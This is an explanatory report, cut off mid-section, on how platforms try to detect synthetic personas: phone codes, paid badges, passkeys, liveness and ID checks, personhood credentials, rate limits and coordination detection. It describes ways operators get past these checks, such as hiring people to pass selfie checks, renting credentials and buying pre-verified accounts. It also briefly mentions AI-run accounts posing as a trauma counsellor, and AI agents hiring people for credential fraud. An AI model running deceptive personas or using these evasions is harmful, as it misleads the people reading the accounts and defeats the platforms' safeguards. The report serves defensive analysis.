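At the average price for X, an operator could buy phone verifications for 1,140 accounts, the number in the fox8 botnet, for about $114. Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

A working persona costs at least this much. These prices cover one code for one new account, and the operator still has to hide its location, give each account a history and keep the platform from linking the accounts. Many codes also fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the buyer pays for failures too, a ten-cent code costs 48 cents per success with the first provider and 11 cents with the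 second.

Dek attributes much of that gap to the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but their data often identifies them as belonging to a business messaging service, and many platforms now block them. A physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's, but it costs more, and vendors need huge banks of phones to use such cards in bulk. Prices are therefore higher where SIM cards are expensive or where buyers must show photo ID, as in Japan and Australia. Demand also affects prices, because one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. A vendor recovers the card's cost on popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then sells verifications for the rest.

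The Cambridge team argues that SIM regulation could discourage manipulation by making accounts more expensive. This seems most plausible for messaging apps. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so an operator who wants to pass as Japanese needs a Japanese number. Facebook accounts don't display one, so an operator can register wherever numbers are cheapest and post about any country.

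In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations drove the increases, though it's impossible to tell from prices alone who was buying or why.

Governments have started to act against the supply of phone verifications. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers. Some vendors still operate from Russia but sell numbers from other countries. This makes little difference to a buyer who only needs a Facebook account, because British numbers cost about two cents more than Russian ones did.

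Operators can also buy engagement to make a new account look popular. The index's methodology page cites a finding by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence that €10 buys 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. In a later test, the centre found such purchases still widely available despite the Digital Services Act, the EU law that regulates online platforms.

### Paying for a checkmark

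A payment shows that the user controls a card or account with money in it. The bank may know whose it is, but the site usually learns only that the charge went through. One card can also pay for many accounts unless the site sets a limit. Payment checks hinder fake personas mainly by making them more expensive to create. A fee of one dollar per account would add $1,140 to the cost of a network the size of fox8, ten times the cost of its phone codes. That could wipe out the profit of a spammer who earns pennies per account, but an investment scammer could recover it from one victim.

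Payment is misleading when a platform presents it as proof of identity. Twitter's blue checkmark used to mean that the company had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. In November 2022, Twitter began selling the mark to subscribers. Within days, an account with a paid checkmark posed as the drugmaker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free.

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The Commission objected that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that the Commission found this exposed users to more scams, including impersonation fraud.

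The fine also covers X's poor advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission based the total on the gravity, duration and impact of all the breaches. The size of the fine is therefore a poor guide to how seriously the Commission took the checkmark.

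The DSA doesn't require platforms to verify anyone. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, explains that the law prohibits misleading users about verification. On that reading, a platform could sell a badge that plainly meant "paying subscriber". But readers who remembered X's old checkmark would assume that someone had checked an identity document before X issued the new one. That assumption helps synthetic personas as well as impersonators.

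### Passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device or password manager creates the pair for one account on one site. It keeps the private key, sometimes copying it to the user's other devices through a provider such as Apple or Google, and gives the site the public key. With the public key the site can check signatures but cannot produce them. When the site later wants a check, the following happens:

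1. The site sends a challenge, which is a long random number it has not used before.
2. The browser adds the site's address, and the device looks for a passkey made for that address. A counterfeit site at another address therefore gets no usable answer.
3. The device asks the user to unlock the passkey with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. It does the comparison itself, so the site never receives the fingerprint or the face.
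4. The device uses the private key to sign a message based on the challenge and the address. The message also records whether the user unlocked the passkey.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. Because the challenge is new, a recording of an earlier answer fails.

A valid signature is strong evidence that whoever answered has the private key, but weaker evidence that a human was present. The site relies on the device or password manager to report the unlocking gesture correctly, and usually can't confirm the gesture independently. A PIN also works for anyone who knows it.

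A passkey check provides no evidence that each account belongs to a different person. A phone creates an unrelated pair of keys for every account, so fifty accounts on one phone look to the site like fifty accounts on fifty phones. Passkey designers wanted this because a key that stayed the same everywhere would let companies track people across sites.

Reddit accurately says a passkey shows that "a human probably did something", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. In Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, chief executive Steve Huffman says he likes the method because somebody "has to touch or do or look at something". That is a real obstacle to a program that runs thousands of accounts unattended, but it would have been a small one for the University of Zurich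 team, which had 34 accounts on r/changemyview. One researcher could have unlocked a phone 34 times in well under an hour.

### Liveness checks and identity documents

Rijo writes in *Explaining liveness detection* (2026) that a liveness check tests whether the face, finger or voice in front of the sensor belongs to a living person who is there now. Some systems ask the user to perform an action. Google's selfie-video check, for example, then tells users to bring their face back to the centre of the picture. Others look for signs of a photograph or a screen, such as a face without depth.

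Under the ISO/IEC 30107 standard, testers measure how often these systems accept a fake and how often they reject a real person. A stricter setting usually reduces the first error but increases the second. The standard deals with fakes held up to the sensor. An attacker can also try to replace the camera's picture with fabricated video, which requires separate protection, so a good score on the standard test isn't enough to show how well a system handles deepfakes.

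A selfie video and Apple's Face ID both use a face, but they give the platform different evidence. The platform or its contractor can examine a selfie video. With Face ID, the phone compares the user's face with the enrolled face and reports only whether they match, so the platform learns roughly what it would learn from a passkey.

Neither check limits a person to one account unless the platform searches for the same face on other accounts, which is difficult at scale. If a system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, searching 100 million stored faces would produce about 100 false matches for every new user. The platform would need a much more accurate measurement or a way to search fewer faces.

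Google uses a cruder limit. According to its *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*, Google stops accepting verifications from a device after people have used it for too many. Users who hit the limit can borrow a friend's phone or try a text-message code instead, and those who fail the selfie video twice must wait 30 days to try it again. The text-message option helps people with broken cameras, but it also means that the cost of passing depends largely on the cheapest accepted method, however good the selfie check may be.

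Meta's video selfie works differently, because Meta compares the face with the photos already on the profile. Meta asks for a selfie when it suspects an intruder has taken over an account or needs to confirm that the user is the owner. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that the company converts the selfie, or the photo on an identity document, into a numerical description of the face and does the same with the profile photos. A match usually takes a minute. If the system finds no match, or the user declines face recognition, an employee may review the material or Meta may ask for another form of proof.

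An operator who gave an account an AI-generated face would have trouble passing this comparison, because no living person looks like that. An operator who used their own face, or a hired person's, would pass. Meta also says that it deletes the numerical descriptions as soon as it finishes the comparison. This protects users' privacy, but it means Meta cannot use them later to discover that the same face was used to confirm many accounts.

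Meta also uses face recognition against some advertisers. Its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* describes comparing faces in suspected scam ads with photos of public figures. This comparison can't match a face that belongs to no real person, or to one of the lesser-known professionals scammers now prefer to imitate.

Meta has sometimes asked advertisers for more proof than it asks of ordinary users. In 2018 it began requiring people who ran political ads in the United States to confirm their identity and location. TechRadar's *Facebook wants you to send a selfie* reports that Facebook has also used a selfie check when people set up ad payments, edited ads, created accounts, or sent friend requests. Checking advertisers makes sense because a persona that buys ads can reach people without attracting followers first, but it does nothing about personas that only post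 and comment.

The most demanding common check combines a government document with a face match. The user photographs a passport or identity card, and software looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed photo with a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users of its chatbot who get a verification request need the physical document and a phone or computer with a camera. A specialist company, Persona Identities, runs the process.

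A successful check gives its operator the user's legal name, but the platform may learn much less. When Reddit introduced checks in the UK for restricted content, the operator, Persona, kept the photos for at most seven days, and Reddit kept only the user's verification status and date of birth, according to FIDO Alliance's *Reddit implements mandatory ID verification for UK users under Online Safety Act*. With only those two facts, Reddit would struggle to notice that one passport had verified ten accounts, because two users with the same date of birth are usually different people.

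### Checking only suspected accounts

Most users never give a platform reason to doubt them, and many would leave if it required a face scan. In 2026, Reddit and X both decided to check only suspicious accounts.

On March 25, Reddit announced that it may ask an account to confirm that a human is behind it if the account shows signs of automation, such as posting implausibly fast. Reddit says such requests will be rare. An account that fails may face restrictions. Reddit began with Face ID and passkeys, which run on the user's own device, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. It is also considering outside biometric services such as World ID, which aims to prove that a user is a unique person without giving the site their name. Reddit calls government ID services its "least preferred" option and uses them where the law requires,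 as in the UK and Australia.

Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that permitted bots have carried an "App" label on their profiles since March 31, and that Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use. But a volunteer moderator who runs a script to speed up routine work could get the label even if they write all their comments by hand.

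X began sending liveness checks to suspected bots in October. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "unusual or automated-looking activity" may trigger one. The user can submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026) reports that X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera. A hand reveals less about the user than a face does, but it would also be less useful for detecting when one person has passed the check for many accounts.

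A check of this kind can make a mediocre detector much safer to use. Suppose a detector flags 95 personas and 198 real people, as in the earlier worked example. The platform sends each of them a selfie request and restricts those who fail. If 97% of the real people and 40% of the personas pass (rates invented for illustration), the platform would restrict 57 personas and 6 real people. Then 90% of its restrictions would be correct, compared with 32% if it restricted everyone the detector flagged.

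The drawback is that 38 flagged personas pass. The platform can keep watching them if it treats a pass as one piece of evidence, but if it clears them permanently, the check gives them protection they didn't have before.

Accounts that a detector doesn't flag as suspicious never face the check. A platform that relied on signals like Botometer's would have sent requests to few of the fox8 accounts.

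Neither company had results to report when it announced its check, and Reddit's later figures don't show whether its check works. Reddit removes 100,000 accounts each day, but PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) points out that these removals are part of an operation that long predates the new policy. In July Reddit added that it was blocking 23 million views of spam a day, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). Both totals could change even if the human check had no effect. It would be more informative to know what share of flagged accounts pass the check and how many of those Reddit later removed for automation.

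Platforms sometimes flag accounts by mistake. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a bug in a new X spam filter wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours in March 2026, and that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had reinstated 99% of them. Asking for a selfie would have been gentler than suspending accounts, provided that people could pass the check. PPC Land describes a Reddit user who said that Instagram had flagged her as automated, rejected the videos she recorded of herself and offered no appeal to a human. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates why a platform needs another route for real people who fail the check.

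Reddit also plans to treat other users' reports, including comments that accuse somebody of being a bot, as evidence. This brings in people who know a community well, but it also lets an organised group harass somebody with an unpopular opinion by reporting them until Reddit demands proof that they are human. Huffman's announcement described no specific safeguard against this.

### How operators pass the stronger checks

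Operators can sometimes fool the camera in a liveness check, but they often don't need to, because the simplest way to pass is to have a real person take the check. If an operator pays someone $6 an hour and each check takes two minutes, the labour costs 20 cents per account, about as much as a text-message verification with an American number. At that rate, one worker could pass checks for 1,140 accounts in 38 hours, for $228.

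If each face could be used for only one account, the operator would need to find, persuade and pay 1,140 different people, any of whom could reveal the scheme. The operator could still hire people, and those who need money might sell the use of their faces cheaply. But the rule would remove the advantage that makes a Sybil attack attractive, which is that the hundredth account costs no more than the second.

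Documents raise a similar problem, because a criminal can use a stolen passport or a fictitious identity assembled from real and invented details. Comparing a selfie with the document photo catches someone who holds another person's passport and looks nothing like the photo, so it matters that the document and the selfie come from the same session. Forged documents are a harder case. Meta has found personas with AI-generated supporting documents, although these were not necessarily identity cards. A platform can catch more forgeries by reading the chip in a modern passport, whose digital signature is hard to forge, or by asking the issuing authority, but neither method is available for every document in every country.

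An account can pass such checks without any forgery if a real person cooperates, for example by verifying it with their own passport and then selling it. In online gaming, this is common enough that FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches, checks some verified players a second time. FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ* gives two reasons: people buy pre-verified profiles, and people use somebody else's identity to validate another account. FACEIT's automated systems look for warning signs such as rapid changes of region, and the company keeps the full criteria secret so that cheaters can't adapt to them.

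FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck Guide* explains that the player scans their face again, without the document, and the system compares the new scan with the record from the original verification. Someone who bought the account fails unless the seller is willing to come back and do the scan. This method requires FACEIT to keep the record, which could be stolen. A platform that deletes face data immediately, as Meta does with its numerical descriptions of faces, must compare the new scan with something else, such as profile photos.

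Even a recheck shows only who was present at that moment, and software can run the account the rest of the time. Huffman says Reddit's check is meant to find out whether a human is using the site now, "regardless of the tooling", so someone who unlocks his phone when asked but lets a language model write all his posts passes legitimately. Reddit accepts this for people who use AI to express their own views, but the same phone unlock would also let through an operator whose model claims to be a trauma counsellor.

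More frequent checks would make this harder, since someone would have to be available to answer each one. But they would also interrupt every real user the platform suspected, and an operator with staff in several time zones could still answer them. The platform gets more from checking when the device, the country or the name on the account changes, because a sale or takeover is more likely then.

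These countermeasures all require the platform to store data about the people it checks. To recognise that a buyer has taken over an account, it must store the seller's face, and to stop one worker from passing the check for a thousand accounts, it must keep a record of everyone who has passed. Personhood credentials aim to enforce a limit on accounts per person without giving the platform a register of who its users are.

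## Can a site confirm that a user is one real person without learning who?

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and smaller organisations argue that AI has made this kind urgent. Their approach relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

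The system has three parties. An issuer, such as a government agency, a charity or a company, checks that somebody is a real person who has not already had a credential from it. The holder keeps the credential on a phone or another device. A site asks the holder for proof. Adler and colleagues set two requirements:

- **Credential limit.** An issuer gives each person at most one credential. Credentials expire, or the issuer checks from time to time that the original holder still has them, so that a stolen or sold one does not work forever.
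- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** The holder appears on each site under a code that exists only there. Nobody can use the credential to connect codes on different sites or trace them to the holder, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

A passport check can meet the first requirement and a throwaway username the second. The difficulty is meeting both at once.

If such a credential works, sites could limit how many accounts one person verifies and stop a suspended user from coming back under a new name. People could also vouch for AI agents that act for them. Adler and colleagues point to the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, which received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments. A credential would also restrict accounts that only repost or like what real people wrote, which produce no text for an AI-text detector to examine.

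The paper describes risks in four areas: unequal access, free expression, the power of issuers and large sites, and attacks or mistakes. For example, readers may discount anyone who chooses not to verify.

### From enrolment to pseudonym

A typical system works like this:

1. The holder's phone picks a very large random number, the secret, and calculates a public key from it. The secret never leaves the phone.
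2. The issuer checks the person, perhaps by reading a passport, and notes that this passport has now served for one credential. It then signs the public key or adds it to a list of valid keys. It doesn't need to record which key went with which passport.
3. When the holder joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's address to produce a code, the site-specific pseudonym. The same secret and address always give the same code.
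4. The phone proves to the site that the code comes from a secret whose public key the issuer approved. It reveals neither the secret nor the key.

The last step needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true while giving them no other information. One of the simplest is Schnorr's protocol. Call the secret x and let the public key be y = g^x, where g is a number everyone knows. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime number, which makes it infeasible to work back from y to x. The phone then proves that it knows x:

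- The phone picks a new random number r and sends t = g^r.
- The site replies with a random challenge c.
- The phone sends z = r + c·x.
- The site checks that g^z = t·y^c.

The check succeeds for a phone that holds x, because g^(r + c·x) equals g^r multiplied by (g^x)^c. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same t could subtract one answer from the other and solve for x. A cheater who doesn't know x can therefore prepare for only one challenge, and the site is extremely unlikely to choose that one. The site learns nothing about x, because the random r masks it. The site could fabricate an equally convincing record on its own by choosing z and c first and then calculating t.

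The phone can use the same secret, x, to make the pseudonym. It converts the site's address into another base number, h, and calculates h^x. It then answers one challenge for both y and h^x, which proves that they share the same x. But the site would still see y, which is the same everywhere and would identify the holder across sites, so a complete system also has to hide y. Adler and colleagues mention one option, a ring signature, which proves that the signer holds one of the keys on a list without showing which one.

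### One person, two accounts, two sites

Suppose Lena opposes the tram line and wants to pose as two residents on a forum called TramTalk, which allows one account per credential. She signs up, and her phone produces the code 7F3A. When she tries again with a new email address and name, her phone produces the same code, and TramTalk refuses the second account because the code is already in its database. If she alters the code, the proof fails. Later she joins a cooking site, RecipeSwap, where her phone produces a different code, C21D.

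| Party | What it learns from the credential |
|---|---|
| TramTalk | 7F3A holds a valid credential and tried to register twice |
| RecipeSwap | C21D holds a valid credential |
| Issuer | Lena enrolled once; nothing about where she uses the credential |
| All three, pooling their records | The same facts, with nothing to connect Lena, 7F3A and C21D |

If Lena uses the same email address or the same unusual browser settings on both sites, they can still match her accounts without the credential. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential does not prevent ordinary tracking. The site can also learn about her from the issuer's name. If only Latvia issues the credential, for example, its holder probably has a link to Latvia.

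### Bans without names

Suppose Lena threatens another member and TramTalk blocks 7F3A. Her credential will produce 7F3A again whatever name, phone number or internet connection she uses, so TramTalk can enforce the ban for years without learning who she is. RecipeSwap doesn't find out about the ban. If TramTalk didn't require a credential, she could return in minutes with a new email address and a ten-cent phone code.

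The ban lasts only as long as Lena keeps the same key. If she reports her phone lost and the issuer approves a new key, TramTalk receives an unfamiliar code and the ban doesn't carry over. Cancelling the old key only stops her from using both. Adler and colleagues recognise that issuers weaken the limit if they make replacement easy, but punish people who have merely lost a phone if they make it difficult.

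Some sites may want to let people keep separate accounts for separate parts of their lives. A site could allow each person three accounts by having the phone add a number from one to three to the address before it calculates the code. The site could not link the three accounts to each other, so a ban on one would not affect the other two.

Bans that people cannot escape also make mistakes more serious. The detectors described earlier wrongly flag many real people, who today can often start again with a new account. Adler and colleagues ask sites that use credentials this way to make their rules easy to find and understand, but someone banned because of a detector's error may have broken no rule and needs a way to appeal.

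### Who decides that somebody is one person?

The cryptography relies on the issuer's assurance that each key belongs to a different person. Adler and colleagues discuss three ways an issuer can check this.

| Method | Does it stop one person enrolling twice? | Who can enrol? | Whom must people trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State document | Usually, within one country; a dual citizen may have two | Anyone with the document; about 850 million people have no official ID | The state, which can refuse or revoke it |
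| Iris or other body scan | Yes, among everyone enrolled, if the matching is accurate enough | Almost anyone who can reach a scanner | The operator and its hardware |
| Vouching by existing members | Poorly, since separate circles can vouch for the same person | Anyone whom enough members know | The first members and their judgement |

An issuer can combine these and does not have to run the underlying check itself. For example, a charity could issue credentials to anyone with a valid passport by reading the signed data on the passport's chip.

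A body-scan system needs to be more accurate as it grows, because it must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. As in the face searches described earlier, more comparisons produce more false matches, and here a false match would stop a real person from enrolling.

### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded. Its Orb device photographs a person's face and irises, checks that they have not enrolled before and issues a credential. When the person uses the credential, their phone presents a zero-knowledge proof with a separate code for each context. Altman's two roles matter for the proposal by Adler and colleagues because three of its authors worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses the connection and says it endorses no particular system.

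By July 2026 more than 39 million people had joined World's network and Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them, according to Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World's cryptocurrency. They had used World ID more than 475 million times since 2023, or about 26 times per verified person. In September 2025 Eightco (2025) reported 16.9 million verified people and a goal of 100 million within a year. Ten months later the total had grown by only about 1.1 million or slightly more.

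Coverage is also uneven. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1.1 million users in North America. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains that people in those countries can download the app but must still visit an Orb to prove they are human. Coinlive reported in June that World would concentrate on a few places, including San Francisco, New York, Japan and South Korea, and reduce its physical presence elsewhere. A social network that required World ID today would lock out nearly all its users, so a site such as Reddit, which is considering World ID, could realistically offer it only as one option among several.

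Regulators have mostly objected to how World enrols people. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, lists these decisions:

- In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had induced people to consent by giving them cryptocurrency.
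- In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order, also because the token payments made consent invalid.

Torpey reports that Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against it. Some governments had lifted earlier restrictions by the time Adler and colleagues wrote. A better zero-knowledge proof would not have satisfied the Kenyan court or the Philippine commission, because the proof protects people when they use the credential, and both objected to what happened before people received it.

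Civil-liberties groups have similarly criticized biometric systems, especially those without strong checks against abuse. In February 2026, Biometric Update reported a digital rights activist's view that World's success in Latin America rests on dubious grounds. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders. It also points out that people can't replace an iris the way they can a password, so a leak could harm someone for life.

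### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

A 2024 European Union regulation requires every member state to offer a free digital wallet, an app that holds official documents and a state-issued set of identity data. The data must be unique to each person within a country. Using the wallet is optional.

EU governments have until December 24, 2026 to introduce a digital identity wallet. Only three of the 27 had done so by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, as saying in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets.

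Even a finished wallet would not yet be a personhood credential, because neither its identity data nor its pseudonyms can both limit how many accounts a person opens and protect their privacy. The identity data can enforce a limit, but *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) explains that sites can also use it to recognise the same person elsewhere. The wallet must also be able to create a separate pseudonym for each site, which protects privacy, but users can delete a pseudonym and get another, and nothing ties it to the identity data.

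Porcelli reports that the Commission has discussed a limited pseudonym as a defence against troll farms, and that the wallet's designers consider it necessary in the long run. No wallet release includes one. Zero-knowledge proofs are closer to deployment, and one published scheme runs in less than a second on a phone. However, it must disclose at least one fact about the holder, and the EU's reference app has not enabled it.

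As a stopgap, Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check the wallet and hand out a fixed number of anonymous tokens each period. The issuer signs each token without seeing it, much as someone could sign a paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The browser uses one token per site session, and the site can confirm only that the token is valid.

This arrangement gives the site no pseudonym for a user, and two tokens from the same person look unrelated, so a site that bans a troll can't recognise them when they return with another token. Porcelli accepts this for reading web pages but says that sites need to be able to recognise and refuse visitors who comment, edit or vote. The cap on tokens is also weak for now, because a user who deletes their pseudonym at the issuer can collect a second batch.

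### Selling and lending credentials

Renting credentials is the most direct way around the limit. Idena, a blockchain project, verified people with tests that everyone took at the same time, to make it hard for one person to hold several identities. But Ohlhaver and colleagues, whose study Porcelli summarises, found that many accounts belonged to hidden pools. "Puppeteers" operated most of these pools with other members' keys and paid the owners only in the better cases. Twenty-three entities held roughly 40% or more of all accounts in May 2022.

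Idena had only several thousand members and its own cryptocurrency, so its experience may not carry over to a state credential that people also need for other purposes. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that if each person has only one credential, selling it means giving up something valuable, and buyers find fewer on offer. Expiry dates and repeated checks reduce what the buyer gets.

Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks including credential fraud, at a median price of $25. If a personhood credential rented for that much, an operator would pay $28,500 for 1,140 accounts, as many as the fox8 botnet had. Phone codes for the same number of accounts on X would cost about $114. A government could easily afford $28,500, but it would also need 1,140 willing people.

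Unlinkability also protects people who buy credentials. A marketing firm that rented 500 of them would look to a site like 500 unrelated people, and the issuers would see nothing unusual. Porcelli mentions a possible deterrent, a token that lets the buyer steal the seller's secret, but it is still only theoretical.

World guards against rented credentials by checking the holder's face again. Its badge for Zoom calls requires a live selfie and the Zoom video to match the photo the Orb took, which is stored on the user's phone. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if an employer chooses. Somebody who rented the credential would need its original owner at each check.

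The strength of the check depends on where it runs. World's existing face check runs on the phone, so the site has to trust that nobody has tampered with the phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft alternative that compares faces in a sealed-off part of a cloud server. This moves the decision off the phone, but the server receives the raw images, so users must trust software they can't inspect.

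### Several issuers, several accounts

If a site accepts credentials from several issuers, one person can hold several accounts. Porcelli expresses the maximum as a sum:

accounts per person ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

Each k is the number of accounts that one accepted issuer's credential allows, assuming every issuer is honest and enforces its limit.

Adler and colleagues accept this deliberately, because anyone who distrusted a single issuer would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. They consider a cap of three accounts per person far less dangerous than 100. In the earlier tram example, 40 personas made an unpopular opinion look like half the town's. With three issuers and one account per credential, an operator acting alone could add only three, making the count 33 out of 103. To add 40, the operator would need 13 accomplices.

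A site can reduce how many accounts one person can open by accepting only issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each serve only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with each other, ideally without exchanging names, whether someone has already used it.

### AI agents with a real person's credential

The proof does not show who is typing, so a holder can verify an account and then let an AI system run it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the credential limits scale. Someone might still use an AI agent and one verified dating profile to deceive people, but they could not run hundreds of such profiles at once.

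A limit of one account per person would have cut the 34 accounts in the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview to at most one for each participating researcher, unless they recruited helpers. The remaining accounts could still have posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim, because the credential confirms that a person is behind an account but not what the account claims about that person. A verified badge could even make an invented story more believable.

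Some companies deliberately support delegation. According to Eightco (2026), World's AgentKit lets developers prove that a verified, unique human operates an AI agent. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World is offering banks similar checks. A marketplace could use such proof to notice that 20 bidders all work for one seller, and to suspend the person behind an agent that cheats. But a site that wants to ban delegation would have to look for other signs of it, such as an account that is active at all hours.

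### The power to exclude

Whoever issues the credential can also refuse it. If enough sites require one, a refusal could shut someone out of much of public life online. Adler and colleagues warn that hostile governments could suppress dissent this way. In Porcelli's system, a state could stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data, even if zero-knowledge proofs hid everything the person read. Participants in *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a user study, also feared that central issuers would gain too much control.

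To reduce the danger, Adler and colleagues recommend several competing issuers, audits, open-source software and alternative routes for people who lose access. They also suggest that sites require a credential only for extra features. That would let people without one keep using the site, but it would also let operators of synthetic personas keep using unverified accounts. A site could exclude unverified accounts from vote totals and trending lists, but this would also reduce the influence of real people who can't or won't verify.

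Competition between issuers also creates a weakness, because one dishonest issuer breaks the per-person limit for every site that accepts its credentials. A government that runs influence operations could issue credentials to thousands of citizens who don't exist. Sites could stop accepting that government's credentials, but its real citizens, including the dissidents who most need anonymity, would then have to find another issuer.

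## What do rate limits, behaviour signals and provenance records add?

A personhood credential would limit how many accounts one person can hold, but few people have one yet. In the meantime, a platform can count how often an account acts, compare accounts with each other, and look for records of where a file or an account came from. These checks don't require users to show a passport or the platform to judge the opinion in a post.

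### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many times someone can do something in a given period. Platforms limit posts, private messages, votes, follows, sign-ups from one device or internet address, and requests that programs send through the platform's official software interface (API). The platform keeps a counter for each account, device or program and, once the limit is reached, refuses further actions until the period ends.

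X allows an unverified account 50 original posts, 200 replies, 500 direct messages and 400 new follows a day. It divides the daily post limit into half-hourly limits, so an account can't use it all at once, and it counts actions from all devices and apps together. The post limit used to be 2,400 a day. Roboin Blog (2026) found the lower figure on X's help page in May and reports that paying subscribers are exempt.

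Limits like these work well against bulk spam. A spammer who used to send 2,400 posts a day from one account now needs 48 accounts. The 48 phone verifications would cost only $4.80 at the average price for X, but the spammer also has to keep all 48 accounts active, and X has 48 chances to notice something odd.

A persona that posts at a human pace never reaches the rate limit. If 1,000 accounts each post ten times a day, they publish 10,000 posts a day while each uses only a fifth of X's allowance. The 34 accounts in the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview posted even less, averaging about one comment each every three days. X would have to set its limit below ten posts a day to slow the 1,000 accounts at all, which would also restrict real people who post often.

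Personas that vote or like posts are even harder to restrain with rate limits, because each needs to act only once. The 40 invented residents who made a town look evenly divided over its tram line needed only one comment each.

Many sites start new accounts on low limits and raise them as the account ages or earns approval from other users. This stops someone who registers 20 accounts in the morning from flooding a forum that afternoon. But an age requirement delays a patient operator only once. The creator of the 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts that Meta disabled was apparently waiting for them to mature. Reputation is harder to acquire than age, although accounts in a network can upvote each other. X's published post limits depend on whether the account is verified, so an operator can buy a higher limit on the first day.

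### Finding accounts that act together

Coordination detection looks for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. *Beyond Disinformation* describes the usual method, which assumes that legitimate users are at least somewhat unique in what they do. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) starts from a network that connects accounts to their actions and turns it into a network of accounts. In practice, an investigator would:

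1. List what each account did in some period, such as the links it shared, the phrases it used and the minutes in which it posted.
2. Connect two accounts whenever they did the same thing, for example by posting the same link within an hour.
3. Give less weight to common actions. A standard weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that took the action. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 500 of them shared gets a weight of 0.7, and a link that five shared gets 5.3.
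4. Compare the overlap with chance. If 1,000 links are in circulation and two accounts each share 20 at random, they should have 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 links in common. Twelve would be extraordinary.
5. Look for dense clusters, in which most accounts have strong ties to most others, and investigate who runs them.

The comparison in step 4 is too simple for real people, who don't choose links at random. Members of a union or fans of a band read the same pages and post at the same times. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also warns that not all coordinated patterns stem from manipulation. A dense cluster is therefore a reason to investigate, but the investigator still needs evidence that the accounts are lying about who they are.

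### How language models weaken the signals

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts on a real platform are fake, so it's hard to measure how well these detectors work. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) addressed this by adding fake campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels (one-way feeds that users subscribe to) covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. An LLM then wrote posts for 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts pushing a fictional story. The campaigns never appeared on Telegram.

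The detectors that compare pairs of channels count their matching posts and adjust for how much the two publish:

tie strength = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

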